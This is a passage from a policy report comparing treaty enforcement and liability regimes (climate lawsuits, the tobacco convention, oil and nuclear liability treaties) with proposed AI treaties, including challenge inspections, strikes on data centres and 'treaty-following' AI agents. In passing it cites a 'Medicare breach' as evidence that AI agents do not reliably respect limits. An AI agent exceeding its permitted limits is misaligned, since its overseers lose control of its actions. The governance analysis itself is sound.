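All four governments responded, but they kept much of the choice about how to do so. The German and Irish rulings probably had the most lasting effect, because legislators turned them into statutes. The Swiss case is the least encouraging, because the Council of Europe's member governments supervise how the judgment is carried out but cannot write Switzerland's climate law.

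Several features of the treaties helped the people who sued. Judges could compare a government's conduct with its own published targets instead of inventing a standard. Governments had also approved the main findings of the UN's climate scientists line by line, which made the science hard for them to dispute in court. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 requires its parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, to let the public obtain environmental information and challenge breaches of environmental law. The European court drew on it when it allowed the Swiss association to sue.

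A similar effort failed in the United States, where 21 young people claimed a constitutional right to a stable climate in *Juliana v. United States*. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that judges could not order the government to produce the plan the plaintiffs wanted, and the Supreme Court declined to revive the case in 2025.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave its opinion on states' climate duties on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked for it at the urging of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges agreed unanimously that a party to the Paris Agreement has only limited freedom over its climate plan. The plan must reflect the highest ambition the party can manage, and the party must take serious steps to achieve it. A party breaks the law if it makes no proper effort, but missing its target is not automatically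 a breach.

The judges also found that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if it has left the treaties or never joined them. That duty includes regulating private companies. A state that breaches it must stop, and may have to compensate other countries if they can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and their losses. The opinion is not binding, but national judges can rely on it, and governments have reason to expect more lawsuits because of it.

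Lawyers might try to extend this reasoning to AI. The same court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that knew a company was about to release a model able to attack foreign hospitals might breach that principle even without an AI treaty. But nobody could say how much testing the law required before release. A treaty that set a compute threshold and named the necessary tests would give judges a standard, as the 25 per cent figure did in the Dutch case. The ICJ could do little against the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, without their consent, because neither accepts its general jurisdiction.

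### Could people sue governments over AI?

Suppose a treaty required outside tests for every model above a threshold, and the Dutch government exempted a local company. A campaign group could ask a Dutch court to enforce the testing duty. If the treaty also required a public register of large models and their tests, the group would already have its main evidence. Drafters could borrow from the Aarhus Convention and require parties to let such groups sue. They could also allow judges to examine secret test results in private.

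It would be harder to persuade a court that a government must do more than the treaty says. Experts disagree far more about the danger from advanced AI than about the cause of global warming, and governments have not approved a scientific account of AI risk line by line. Without such an account, judges would probably leave the decision to ministers.

Lawsuits are also slow. Urgenda went to court in 2013 and won its final ruling in 2019. The Swiss women first challenged their government in 2016 and waited until 2024 for a final ruling. Courts would have the least influence in the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. American judges refused to supervise climate policy in *Juliana*, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Lawsuits would be more useful in European countries that might otherwise relax their rules to attract data centres.

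### Responses in the draft AI treaties

The strictest draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sets deadlines of days rather than the months allowed under the Montreal procedure. A party that suspects another of cheating notifies that party and the treaty's agency. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The accuser can ask the agency's executive council for a challenge inspection if the explanation does not settle the matter, or without waiting for an answer. Once the council approves the inspection by majority vote, the accused state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year on any party's territory, unless the council changes the limit.

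If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft calls Protective Actions a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. If the target is a party to the treaty, it must accept the action without retaliating.

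The main danger is that a single party may act on what it considers "credible evidence", and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Faulty intelligence could therefore lead to an attack on a harmless data centre, and a nuclear-armed state might not honour its promise to accept the strike. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Few international lawyers would call a training run an armed attack, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any other treaty. The treaty also could not remove the rights of states that had not joined it.

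These powers would be most credible against small countries. A majority of the draft's 15-member council could find the United States or China in breach, but that country would veto any action by the Security Council, and a military strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues' two-member council could not make that finding, because it acts by consensus and the accused country would be one of its members. Victor noted in the 1990s that only powerful states could enforce agreements on their own.

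The United States can put pressure on China by cutting its supply of advanced chips, and China can restrict exports of the rare earth metals that American industry needs. Each can also threaten to resume its own training. That threat would probably deter cheating the most, but carrying it out would bring back the race that the treaty was meant to end. Threats of smaller retaliation might be easier to believe. For each kind of breach, the treaty could let the other government suspend a specific set of benefits, such as export licences after a refused inspection, and require it to restore them once the breach ended.

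### A slow remedy for a fast technology

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had about 35 weeks to decide an ordinary case. In that time, a developer with 1,000 H100 chips could complete 21 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another. If algorithms improved at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about half over the same period.

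Even the strict draft might be too slow. A site with 10,000 chips could finish a training run at the limit in about 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. Stopping afterwards would not remove the trained model, whereas the ozone layer could recover once Russia stopped making CFCs.

A treaty could shorten the delay by separating the order to stop from the judgment on who is at fault. The strict draft does this for training runs that a state has reported. If monitoring shows worrying behaviour, the agency can order a pause at once and investigate afterwards. Drafters could extend the rule to suspicious sites, requiring the chips there to stop running until inspectors had checked the site. False alarms would be expensive for companies, and a rival might raise them on purpose, so the pause would need a short time limit and compensation for mistakes. The pause would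 still depend on the state obeying the order.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes making compliance automatic for the AI agents that governments use, which would avoid some of this delay. An agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. A military agent, for example, could reject an order to attack another party's hospitals or power grid. Monitoring of the instructions that states give their agents might then not need to be as intrusive, and the agents could not exploit loopholes as freely. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, leaving those of private companies for later, and it would not stop people from training a banned model.

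The main difficulty with the proposal is that a government would have to prove to its rivals that all its agents followed the treaty, including those in secret military systems, and that it had not kept an unrestricted copy. To verify this, inspectors would need much of the access that the proposal is supposed to make unnecessary. Developers would also have to make agents obey the treaty reliably, and the Medicare breach shows that they cannot yet count on agents to respect simpler limits.

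## Has the tobacco treaty led to lawsuits against companies?

The climate campaigners in the Netherlands and Switzerland sued their governments, whereas Article 19 of the WHO tobacco convention commits governments to consider how courts could hold companies liable for the harm they cause. This is encouraged litigation, in which a treaty provision prompts states to pass, strengthen or use national laws against those responsible but leaves the cases to national courts.

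### What Article 19 requires

The article has five paragraphs, which WHO FCTC (2023), a report by the convention's secretariat, sets out in turn:

1. Parties "shall consider" passing laws, or promoting the ones they have, to deal with criminal and civil liability, including compensation where appropriate.
2. Parties exchange information on the health effects of tobacco, on their laws and on relevant court rulings.
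3. Parties help one another in legal proceedings over liability.
4. The convention does not limit any right a party already has to use another party's courts.
5. The Conference of the Parties may consider international approaches to liability and ways to support governments that act.

The word "shall" makes the first paragraph of Article 19 binding, but it only requires governments to consider acting. A government that asked its lawyers about suing tobacco companies, read their advice and did nothing would have complied. The duty to exchange information is firmer, though a party can largely meet it by answering questions in its regular report. The duty to help in legal proceedings applies only "as appropriate and mutually agreed", so a government can decline. Article 19 gives neither smokers nor governments a right to compensation, so any claim against a company has to rest on national law.

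Negotiators stopped there partly because national laws differ so much on fault, evidence and who may claim. Some developing countries wanted rules on compensation in the treaty, while others preferred to leave the matter to their own courts. As a compromise, Article 4.5 of the convention describes liability as an important part of tobacco control, "as determined by each Party within its jurisdiction". Some governments also had money at stake because they made cigarettes themselves. In South Korea the state had a monopoly until 1987, and smokers later sued it alongside KT&G, the company that took over the business, according to the Seoul High Court's *2020NA2047374 Claim for Damages* (2026).

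### From expert group to expert group

The parties first discussed how to carry out Article 19 in 2010, five years after the convention took effect. The secretariat told them that the article was one of the few on which it could see no notable progress. Two years later it offered them ambitious options, including a protocol on liability, a standing body to hear complaints and a compensation fund. The parties chose to set up an expert group, and in 2014 they asked it to focus on helping countries strengthen civil claims under their own laws.

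The group's main product was a civil liability toolkit, an online guide that the parties adopted in 2016. It covers claims by smokers, individually or as a group, claims by governments for the cost of health care, and lawsuits to enforce tobacco laws. It also lists procedural reforms that would make these cases easier to prove, cheaper or faster, and ways to collect compensation from foreign companies. In 2023 the secretariat still called Article 19 "one of the least-implemented articles" of the convention.

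Several parties asked for a new discussion, which the Covid-19 pandemic delayed. At their tenth conference (COP10), in Panama in February 2024, the parties re-established the expert group (WHO FCTC, 2024). They asked the group to review what countries had done, find ways to stop companies escaping liability through reorganisations and investments, and look into a method for estimating the health costs of tobacco.

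The expert group surveyed the parties for its report to COP11 in November 2025. Of the 51 that replied, five said they had fully implemented Article 19, 37 said they had partly implemented it and nine had taken no action, according to the summary in the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Liability (Article 19 of the WHO FCTC)* (2025). The five are about 10 per cent of those that replied and less than 3 per cent of all parties. The survey probably overstates implementation, because governments assessed themselves, fewer than a third of the parties replied, and those that had taken action had more reason to answer.

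The meaning of "implementation" is also unclear. WHO FCTC's *Third meeting of the Expert Group on Implementation of Article 19* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed about which lawsuits fall under Article 19 and worried about seeming to interpret the convention, which only the parties may do. A country could count an old law on defective products as partial implementation even if nobody had ever used it against a tobacco company.

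The experts recommended 30 options, and their draft decision asked the parties to apply them. In committee, the parties softened this to wording that "invites" them to "consider" the options, as appropriate in their national context and taking full account of their own laws (WHO FCTC, *Second report of Committee A*, 2025). The full conference adopted the decision with that wording fifteen years after the parties first took up a duty to consider acting. *FCTC COP11*, a summary by the campaign group ASH, reproduces the wording.

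The committee's text goes further on remedies outside the courts. In it, the committee asks the secretariat for a tool that countries can use to find gaps in their administrative systems, and for a report on measures such as penalties imposed by regulators. The committee also invites WHO to work out how governments could recover costs through levies and surcharges on the industry.

### Five sets of lawsuits

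At least 60 national, regional and local governments in 21 countries have sued tobacco companies over health costs since American states settled their cases in the late 1990s. That count comes from *Smoking costs countries billions in health care* (2025), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom The Examination. It found that, of these governments, only the Canadian provinces and territories had obtained payment. The table compares the American cases with four later ones.

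| Claimant | First suit | Legal basis | Relation to the treaty | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1994 | Consumer protection and competition laws, among others | Settled before the treaty existed; the US never joined | Settlements in 1997 and 1998 |
| Canadian provinces | 1998 | Special provincial statutes | First statutes older than the treaty | Settlement; payments began in August 2025 |
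| Nigeria's federal and state governments | 2007 | General civil law | Party since 2005 | All dropped, dismissed or pending in February 2025 |
| South Korea's health insurer | 2014 | Defective products, misleading consumers and other civil wrongs | Party since 2005 | Lost twice; Supreme Court appeal pending in December 2026 |
| Brazil's federal government | 2019 | General civil liability law | Party since 2005 | In October 2025, lawyers expected a ruling in 2026 |

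#### The United States

For four decades American smokers routinely lost their cases, because companies persuaded courts that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, argued instead that the state had not chosen the risk but had to pay for smokers' care. Leaked papers soon showed that the companies had known for decades that their products were harmful and addictive.

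Several courts found the states' losses too indirect for some of their claims, but let the cases continue under consumer protection and competition laws that did not require proof of direct harm. The companies settled with four states separately and with the other 46 in November 1998. They agreed to pay the states for as long as they sold cigarettes in the country, change their marketing and release millions of internal documents. The 46-state deal was worth about $206 billion over its first 25 years.

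#### Canada

British Columbia passed a law in 1997 to help it recover health costs and sued tobacco companies the following year. A court struck the law down in 2000, so the province wrote a new one and sued again. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the second law in September 2005. By 2015 all ten provinces had passed similar laws and sued.

Most of those statutes came after Canada ratified the convention in November 2004, and they are the kind of "legislative action" that Article 19 describes. But the provinces copied British Columbia's law, which was older than the treaty. The court's 2005 ruling also gave them a better reason to act than Article 19, which only requires parties to consider acting.

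Two class actions by Quebec smokers pushed three tobacco companies to settle. The smokers sued in 1998, won about C$15 billion in 2015 and won again on appeal in March 2019. The companies, affiliates of Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco, then sought protection from their creditors, and a court combined all the claims against them into one negotiation. The provinces and territories accepted a settlement of C$32.5 billion in 2024. Governments receive about 76 per cent of it and the Quebec smokers about 13 per cent.

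No province had to prove its case at trial. The governments' share is less than 3 per cent of the estimated cost of treating smoking-related disease, according to The Examination. Campaigners also complained that the deal does not require companies to publish documents or help reduce smoking.

#### South Korea

South Korea's National Health Insurance Service deliberately kept its April 2014 claim narrow. It sought the 53.3 billion won (then about $50 million) it had spent on 3,465 long-term smokers with one of three cancers closely linked to tobacco. The legal database Tobacco Control Laws lists the grounds as defective design, misleading consumers and other wrongs under Korean law, but does not list Article 19 of the treaty.

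The insurer lost in 2020 and again on 15 January 2026. The Seoul High Court held that it had suffered no loss of its own, because the law required it to pay for patients' care. The insurer also could not show that smoking had caused each patient's illness. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Big Tobacco beats Korea's national health insurer. Again* (2026) reported that the judges wanted to know when and how long each person had smoked, their earlier health, their habits and their family history. The insurer had asked the court to lighten its burden of proof, as Korean courts do in pollution cases, but the judges refused because smokers buy cigarettes by choice.

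In earlier cases, Korean courts accepted that smoking had caused some claimants' cancer but still ruled against them. They found no defect in the cigarettes and no unlawful conduct by the makers, partly because the public knew that smoking was dangerous. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, the insurer argues that the dangers were not widely understood in the 1960s and 1970s, when most of the patients started smoking, and that companies hid the evidence, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Korean Insurer Appeals to Supreme Court in Tobacco Fight* (2026). The case was still pending on 4 December, when Edaily's *담배가 폐암 일으킨다는데…담배소송 13년째 쟁점은 ‘인과관계 입증’* (2026) reported calls from medical and legal scholars to reconsider how claimants must prove causation.

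#### Nigeria and Brazil

Nigeria's federal government and at least eight of its states began suing tobacco companies in 2007, and much of the litigation was about procedure. Philip Morris International refused court papers that a courier brought to its Swiss office. A Nigerian judge allowed the attorney general to give notice through advertisements in two Swiss newspapers, but the Swiss justice ministry objected. After two years of attempts to serve the company, the attorney general dropped it from the federal case in 2010.

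The third paragraph of Article 19, under which parties help one another in legal proceedings, might have eased this sort of problem. But Switzerland has signed the convention and never ratified it, so it had no duty to help.

Nigeria later had more success without a lawsuit. In December 2023, its competition and consumer regulator announced that British American Tobacco would pay $110 million to resolve an investigation into the company.

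Brazil sued Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco and their local affiliates in 2019. The parent companies argued that Brazilian courts had no power over them because they had never sold cigarettes there. Brazilian campaigners reply that the parent companies set the strategy, designed the products and took the profits. If Brazil wins, it will be the first government in the global south to win such a case.

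### Did the treaty cause the litigation?

The timing of the lawsuits is evidence against the treaty having caused them. The American states sued and settled before the treaty existed, and foreign governments immediately copied them. More than 30 of those governments sued in American courts, where a judge ruled against Guatemala in 1999. The Marshall Islands lost in its own supreme court in 2002. South Korea's national health insurer sued nine years after the country joined the convention, and Brazil's government sued more than 13 years after Brazil joined. Both followed a model that American lawyers had made famous in the 1990s.

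Article 19 could still have helped in ways that court papers would rarely record. Officials who want to sue can cite it when a finance ministry objects, and the toolkit saves their lawyers some research. The expert group discussed the Canadian, Nigerian and Brazilian cases in its review of national practice, but that shows only that the experts thought these cases relevant. None of the five sets of cases clearly shows a government changing its law or going to court because of Article 19, which is the evidence needed to credit the treaty.

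### What the successful claimants had

The Examination's *Tobacco companies win — again — in South Korean lawsuit* (2026) found that no government has won a trial over the health costs of smoking. The US government won a racketeering case against tobacco companies in 2006, but the judge had already thrown out its claims for medical costs. Governments that received money got it through settlements, so the useful question is what made companies fear losing enough to settle.

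The Canadian statutes removed the obstacles that had defeated other governments. They let a province sue for its own losses, which answers the objection that only smokers had suffered harm. A government also normally has to prove that a company's misconduct made people smoke and that smoking made them ill. Under British Columbia's law, the province has to prove that the company broke a duty to smokers and that smoking can cause the disease. The court then presumes both of the usual points across the population, and the company has to disprove them. A 1994 Florida law had also made such claims easier to prove.

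The statutes allow statistical proof as well. If smokers get a disease *R* times as often as other people, and smoking explains the difference, the share of smokers' cases due to smoking is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

If smoking doubles the risk of a disease, it causes half of the cases among smokers, so at any higher risk it is more likely than not to have caused a given smoker's illness. If it raises the risk tenfold, it causes 90 per cent of them. Studies have attributed at least that proportion of the three cancers in the Korean case to smoking. At 90 per cent, smoking would account for about 3,120 of the 3,465 patients and 48 billion won of the insurer's costs, though nobody could say which patients would have fallen ill anyway. An insurer that pays for all of them can estimate its losses without knowing this, but the Korean court required it to show that smoking had caused each patient's illness.

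Quebec's law let smokers use statistics in their class actions too. The trial judge included people with lung cancer who had smoked the equivalent of a packet a day for 12 years. Every patient in the Korean claim had smoked the equivalent of a packet a day for at least 20 years, but the insurer still lost. The Korean judges had some reason to be cautious, because the patients included coal miners, an asbestos factory manager and people exposed to Agent Orange. A court could allow for such cases by reducing the award, and under a statute like British Columbia's the company would have to show by how much.

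Internal company documents mattered most in the United States, where they shifted the dispute from personal choice to deceit. Later claimants can use them because they are now public, but they deal mainly with American and British companies. The most damaging ones had little direct relevance to most of the Korean claim, since all 3,465 patients had smoked KT&G's cigarettes and only 154 had also smoked brands made by Philip Morris or British American Tobacco.

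The toolkit recommends several of the same reforms, including changes to the rules of proof. Rob Cunningham of the Canadian Cancer Society attributes Canada's success to passing laws before suing, and thinks other countries could repeat it. Few parties to the convention have passed such laws, although they have known for years what would help.

### Underused or too weak?

The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a campaign group, calls Article 19 one of the convention's "most powerful yet underutilized" articles and argues that liability can deter misconduct and turn the public against the industry. Even a lawsuit that recovers little money can force companies to disclose what they knew.

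Eight campaigners and researchers argue in BMJ's *Can COP11 Help Determine What Can Be Done Beyond the Courts* (2025) that governments have paid too little attention to remedies other than litigation, which favours whoever has more money and time. A regulator could fine a company or suspend its business without waiting years for a judgment. A levy could recover costs immediately, and they mention environmental taxes on tobacco in Gambia, Chad and Benin. They want governments to use these measures alongside lawsuits.

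Nigeria's experience supports their point about speed. But a levy neither establishes that a company did anything wrong nor makes its documents public, and governments could tax tobacco long before Article 19 existed. Reading the article more broadly would make its record look better without showing that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

A sceptic can attribute the treaty's litigation record to its wording. "Shall consider" doesn't require governments to pass a law, sue or achieve any result, so they can do nothing and still comply. Governments have recovered large sums in two places, but neither recovery depended on this provision. Philip Morris International adds that courts around the world have dismissed these claims "under well-established legal principles". That is broadly true of cost-recovery suits, but legislatures can change many of those principles, as the Canadian provinces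 did.

The sceptics have the stronger case about what Article 19 has done so far. The campaigners are right that its advice is sound, but advice does not have to be in a treaty. A duty to let governments and victims use statistical evidence, for example, would have given the parties a specific rule to put into law, and reviewers could have checked whether they had done so. Such a duty would also have been much harder to negotiate, and it would not have helped Nigeria serve court papers in Switzerland.

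### The treaty as a defence

The convention has been more useful for defending governments against legal challenges from tobacco companies or their allies than for suing the companies. In 2010 Philip Morris brought an arbitration claim against Uruguay under an investment treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland. It objected to a rule requiring health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of each packet, and to another allowing only one version of each brand, which prevented a company from selling "light" and regular cigarettes under the same name.

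The arbitrators dismissed the claim in July 2016 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs, and the tribunal's costs. WHO and the convention's secretariat had submitted a brief supporting Uruguay. The tribunal accepted that a country with limited resources did not have to do its own research on each measure and could rely on the evidence behind the convention. Articles 11 and 13, on packaging and advertising, helped Uruguay show that it was pursuing a genuine health policy and had not singled out a foreign investor.

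Australia faced three legal challenges after it required plain tobacco packaging in 2011, with drab colours and no logos. Its High Court rejected the companies' constitutional claim in 2012. An arbitration tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's investment claim in 2015 for a reason unrelated to the tobacco convention. The company had restructured to gain protection under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong when the dispute was already foreseeable. The third challenge came from Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia, which complained to the WTO.

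A WTO panel ruled in favour of Australia's plain-packaging law in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. Guidelines under the tobacco convention recommend that parties consider plain packaging. The panel used them as evidence that Australia's law was justified, but declined to treat them as an international standard, which would have given the law a presumption in its favour under trade rules. The High Court in London also gave weight to the convention and its guidelines when it rejected tobacco companies' challenge to Britain's plain-packaging rules in 2016.

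The threat of litigation still did harm despite these victories. Uruguay spent six years fighting its case, with financial help from the American philanthropist Michael Bloomberg. New Zealand delayed its own plain-packaging law to see how Australia fared.

The defence worked best where the convention was specific. Under Article 11, warnings should cover at least half of the main surfaces of a packet, so Uruguay could present its 80 per cent rule as a stronger version of an agreed policy. The text gave less support to the rule of one version per brand. One of the three arbitrators noted that the convention did not require it and would have found against Uruguay on that point. A government facing an investment claim over a cost-recovery statute could cite Article 19 to show that its aim was legitimate, but the article does not specify what such a statute should contain.

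## Which liability treaties have worked, and why have others never taken effect?

Article 19 of the tobacco convention leaves each government to decide who may sue, what they must prove and how much they can recover. A liability convention sets these rules itself, so courts in every member country apply the same ones. Since 1960 governments have adopted such conventions for oil spills, nuclear accidents, hazardous waste, chemical cargoes and industrial pollution. The funds set up under the oil conventions have compensated victims for more than 45 years, while three of the other treaties have never taken effect.

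### How the oil conventions work

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted beaches in Britain and France. A Bermuda company owned the ship, which flew the Liberian flag, and BP had chartered it. British officials had trouble finding anyone to sue and eventually served a writ on a sister ship in Singapore. The owners settled with the two governments for £3 million.

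Governments then negotiated a convention on the shipowner's liability in 1969 and another creating a fund in 1971. Improved versions of both, adopted in 1992, now apply. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which administer the system from London, describe its main parts in the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025):

- **One party pays.** Victims claim against the tanker's registered owner and may not sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors. They do not have to work out who made the mistake. The owner can try to recover the money from others afterwards.
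- **Liability is strict.** The owner must pay even if nobody was at fault. It escapes only by proving that the cause was war, a grave natural disaster, sabotage by someone else or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids.
- **The owner's liability has a cap**, which rises with the size of the ship. An owner loses the cap if it meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result.
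- **Insurance is compulsory** for tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, the heavier kinds that do not evaporate quickly. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. Ships from countries outside the convention also need a certificate of insurance to enter a party's ports.
- **A fund pays the rest**, up to a limit of its own. It also pays if the owner has a valid defence or cannot afford the claims, though not for damage caused by war.
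- **One country's courts hear the case.** Victims must sue where the damage occurred. Other parties must enforce the final judgment without reopening the case, unless the claimant won by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

Insurers can cover strict liability because the cap sets the most they could lose, and victims can accept the cap because the fund pays claims above it.

### A spill causing SDR 500 million of damage

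The conventions set their limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit whose value the International Monetary Fund calculates from several currencies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, used a rate of about $1.44 per SDR (IMO, 2026).

Suppose a tanker with a gross tonnage of 80,000 spills its cargo and causes damage of SDR 500 million, or about $720 million. The owner's liability is capped at SDR 4.51 million for the first 5,000 units of tonnage plus SDR 631 for each further unit, which comes to about SDR 51.8 million. The main fund raises the total available to SDR 203 million, and an optional supplementary fund raises it to SDR 750 million.

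| Who pays | Calculation in SDR million | Payment in SDR million |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | 4.51 + (75,000 × 0.000631) | 51.8 |
| Main fund | 203 − 51.8 | 151.2 |
| Supplementary fund | 500 − 203 | 297.0 |
| Total | | 500.0 |

If the country had joined only the main fund, victims would share SDR 203 million and receive about 41 per cent of their losses. If the owner had vanished and had no insurance, the main fund would pay the owner's share too.

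Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea a year pay into the funds in proportion to the amount they receive. Companies in India received 17 per cent of the oil counted for the main fund in 2024. On that year's figures, they would pay about SDR 26 million towards this spill, even if it happened in Europe. Shipowners have also voluntarily agreed to reimburse half of what the supplementary fund pays. In this example, that would be SDR 148.5 million, raising the shipping industry's share of the total from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

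### Membership and claims

By March 2025, 145 states had joined the 1992 convention on shipowners' liability. The IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026) lists 122 members of the main fund and 33 of the supplementary fund as of January 2026. Solomon Islands was due to join both in November.

The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million since 1978. The supplementary fund has never had to pay. Many of the claims are small. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in February 2023, more than 40,000 people and organisations claimed, mostly for lost fishing income, and 36,873 claims had led to a payment by the end of 2025.

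The *Gulfstream* spill is a better test of the design. The barge capsized off Tobago in February 2024 with no insurer, no confirmed owner and no known flag. Angolan authorities detained the tug linked to it, but the tug escaped. The victims would probably have received nothing under ordinary law, but the main fund had paid them about TT$44 million (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025.

The system can also leave large losses uncompensated. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available for losses that Spanish courts later put at more than €1.5 billion. Governments had agreed to raise the compensation limits by about half, but the increase applied only from November 2003, according to a guide republished by the Fuels Industry Association of South Africa. The increase did not need ratification because the conventions let IMO's legal committee raise the limits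 unless a quarter of the parties object.

Some governments also neglect their duty to report oil deliveries. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had not submitted all their reports to the main fund, and the Dominican Republic was missing 26 years of them. The fund now postpones payments to public authorities in a state that is two or more years behind, but still pays private victims there. Even so, companies had paid 98 per cent of the contributions due.

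A newer danger is old tankers that carry sanctioned oil with doubtful insurance or none. If one causes a large spill, oil companies in other countries will pay the owner's share. The insured fleet is still large. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* counts 7,814 ships in a voluntary agreement under which owners of small tankers reimburse the main fund, with nearly all of these ships covered by the main group of ship insurers.

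The United States belongs to neither convention. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed its own law in 1990. That law set higher limits and let individual states impose unlimited liability, which the conventions would have prevented. China has joined the convention on shipowners' liability, but its membership of the main fund covers only Hong Kong.

### Nuclear liability

The nuclear conventions share most of the same features. Western European governments adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention, sponsored by the International Atomic Energy Agency and open to all countries, followed in 1963. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, require it to have insurance or other financial cover, and send claims to the courts of one country. They also largely protect the companies that designed and supplied the reactor from liability. American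 manufacturers had been unwilling to sell reactors abroad without that protection.

For decades, most of the countries with the most reactors were outside the Vienna Convention, and many were outside the Paris Convention too. The Soviet Union had joined neither when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so farmers abroad had no claim under either treaty. A joint protocol adopted in 1988 lets victims in countries that belong to one convention claim for accidents in countries that belong to the other. It took effect in April 1992, according to UNEP. Russia did not join the Vienna Convention until 2005.

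A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997, adds a pool of money from governments. It needed five ratifications from states with a large combined nuclear capacity and took effect only in April 2015, after Japan joined. Negotiators wrote an exception that let the United States, which ratified in 2008, keep its law allowing victims to sue companies other than the operator. The operator's insurance also covers those companies. China has not joined any of the three treaties.

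Japan had joined none of the international nuclear liability conventions when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. Its law made the operator, Tepco, liable without a cap but required insurance or other cover of only ¥120 billion. Tepco has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times the required cover, with government support. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires operators to cover at least €700 million, which would also have been far too little. Nuclear liability rules can organise claims after a major accident, but most of the money has to come from sources other than insurance.

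### Three treaties that never took effect

| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Ratifications now | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention | 1993 | 3 | 0 | Not in force |
| Basel liability protocol | 1999 | 20 | About 12 | Not in force |
| Kiev protocol | 2003 | 16 | 1 | Not in force |
| Hazardous cargo convention | 1996, revised 2010 | 12, with conditions on shipping and cargo | 13 | In force from 29 November 2027 |
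| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol | 2010 | 40 | More than 50 | In force since 2018 |

The broadest of these is the Lugano Convention, the Council of Europe's 1993 *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage*. It covers almost any business activity that is dangerous to the environment, including making chemicals, handling waste and using modified organisms. It makes the operator strictly liable, gives the public access to environmental information, and lets environmental groups ask courts to stop an unlawful activity. It has no liability cap and no compensation fund, and requires financial cover only "where appropriate", so an insurer would find the risk hard to price. Nine states signed and none has ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*. Germany and the United Kingdom did not sign. The EU later adopted its own directive, which relies on public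 authorities to make polluters repair environmental damage and does not give private victims a claim.

The *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements* (1999) adds liability rules to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Usually the exporter, or whoever else gave official notice of the shipment, is strictly liable until the disposal company takes possession, and the disposal company is liable after that. Both must have insurance. Developing countries wanted a permanent compensation fund but did not get one.

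The protocol needs a twentieth ratification to take effect, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*. Ecolex's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements* lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Botswana and Colombia among the members. France, Britain, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland signed in 2000 but did not ratify. The states most likely to receive waste wanted the protocol, but richer states had less reason to join because it would mainly have exposed their companies to new claims. EU countries had also banned exports of hazardous waste to most developing countries by then, which made the protocol seem less urgent to them.

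The Kiev protocol covers industrial accidents that pollute rivers and lakes across a border. In January 2000 a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, burst and sent cyanide into the Tisza and the Danube, killing fish across Hungary. The following year the UN Economic Commission for Europe asked governments about the Lugano Convention and collected their answers in *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001). Governments then chose to write a narrower treaty than Lugano, and industry and insurers took part in the talks. The protocol imposes strict liability, caps it at no more than SDR 40 million and requires financial cover. Twenty-four states signed it in 2003, but only Hungary, the main victim at Baia Mare, has ratified it.

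### Hazardous cargo at sea

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention applies the oil model to more than 2,000 other cargoes, including chemicals, fertilisers and liquefied gas. Shipowners would be strictly liable up to a cap and would need insurance. A fund financed by companies that receive the cargo would raise total compensation to a maximum of SDR 250 million per incident. The IMO expects about 65,000 ships to need certificates.

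Governments adopted the first version of the HNS Convention in 1996, but it never took effect. Oil has relatively few large importers, while a party to the HNS Convention would have to identify every company that received enough of any listed substance to owe contributions. A state that counted these imports carefully might also burden its own companies while other states reported nothing. The 2010 revision stopped counting packaged goods and required states to submit their import figures when they ratified.

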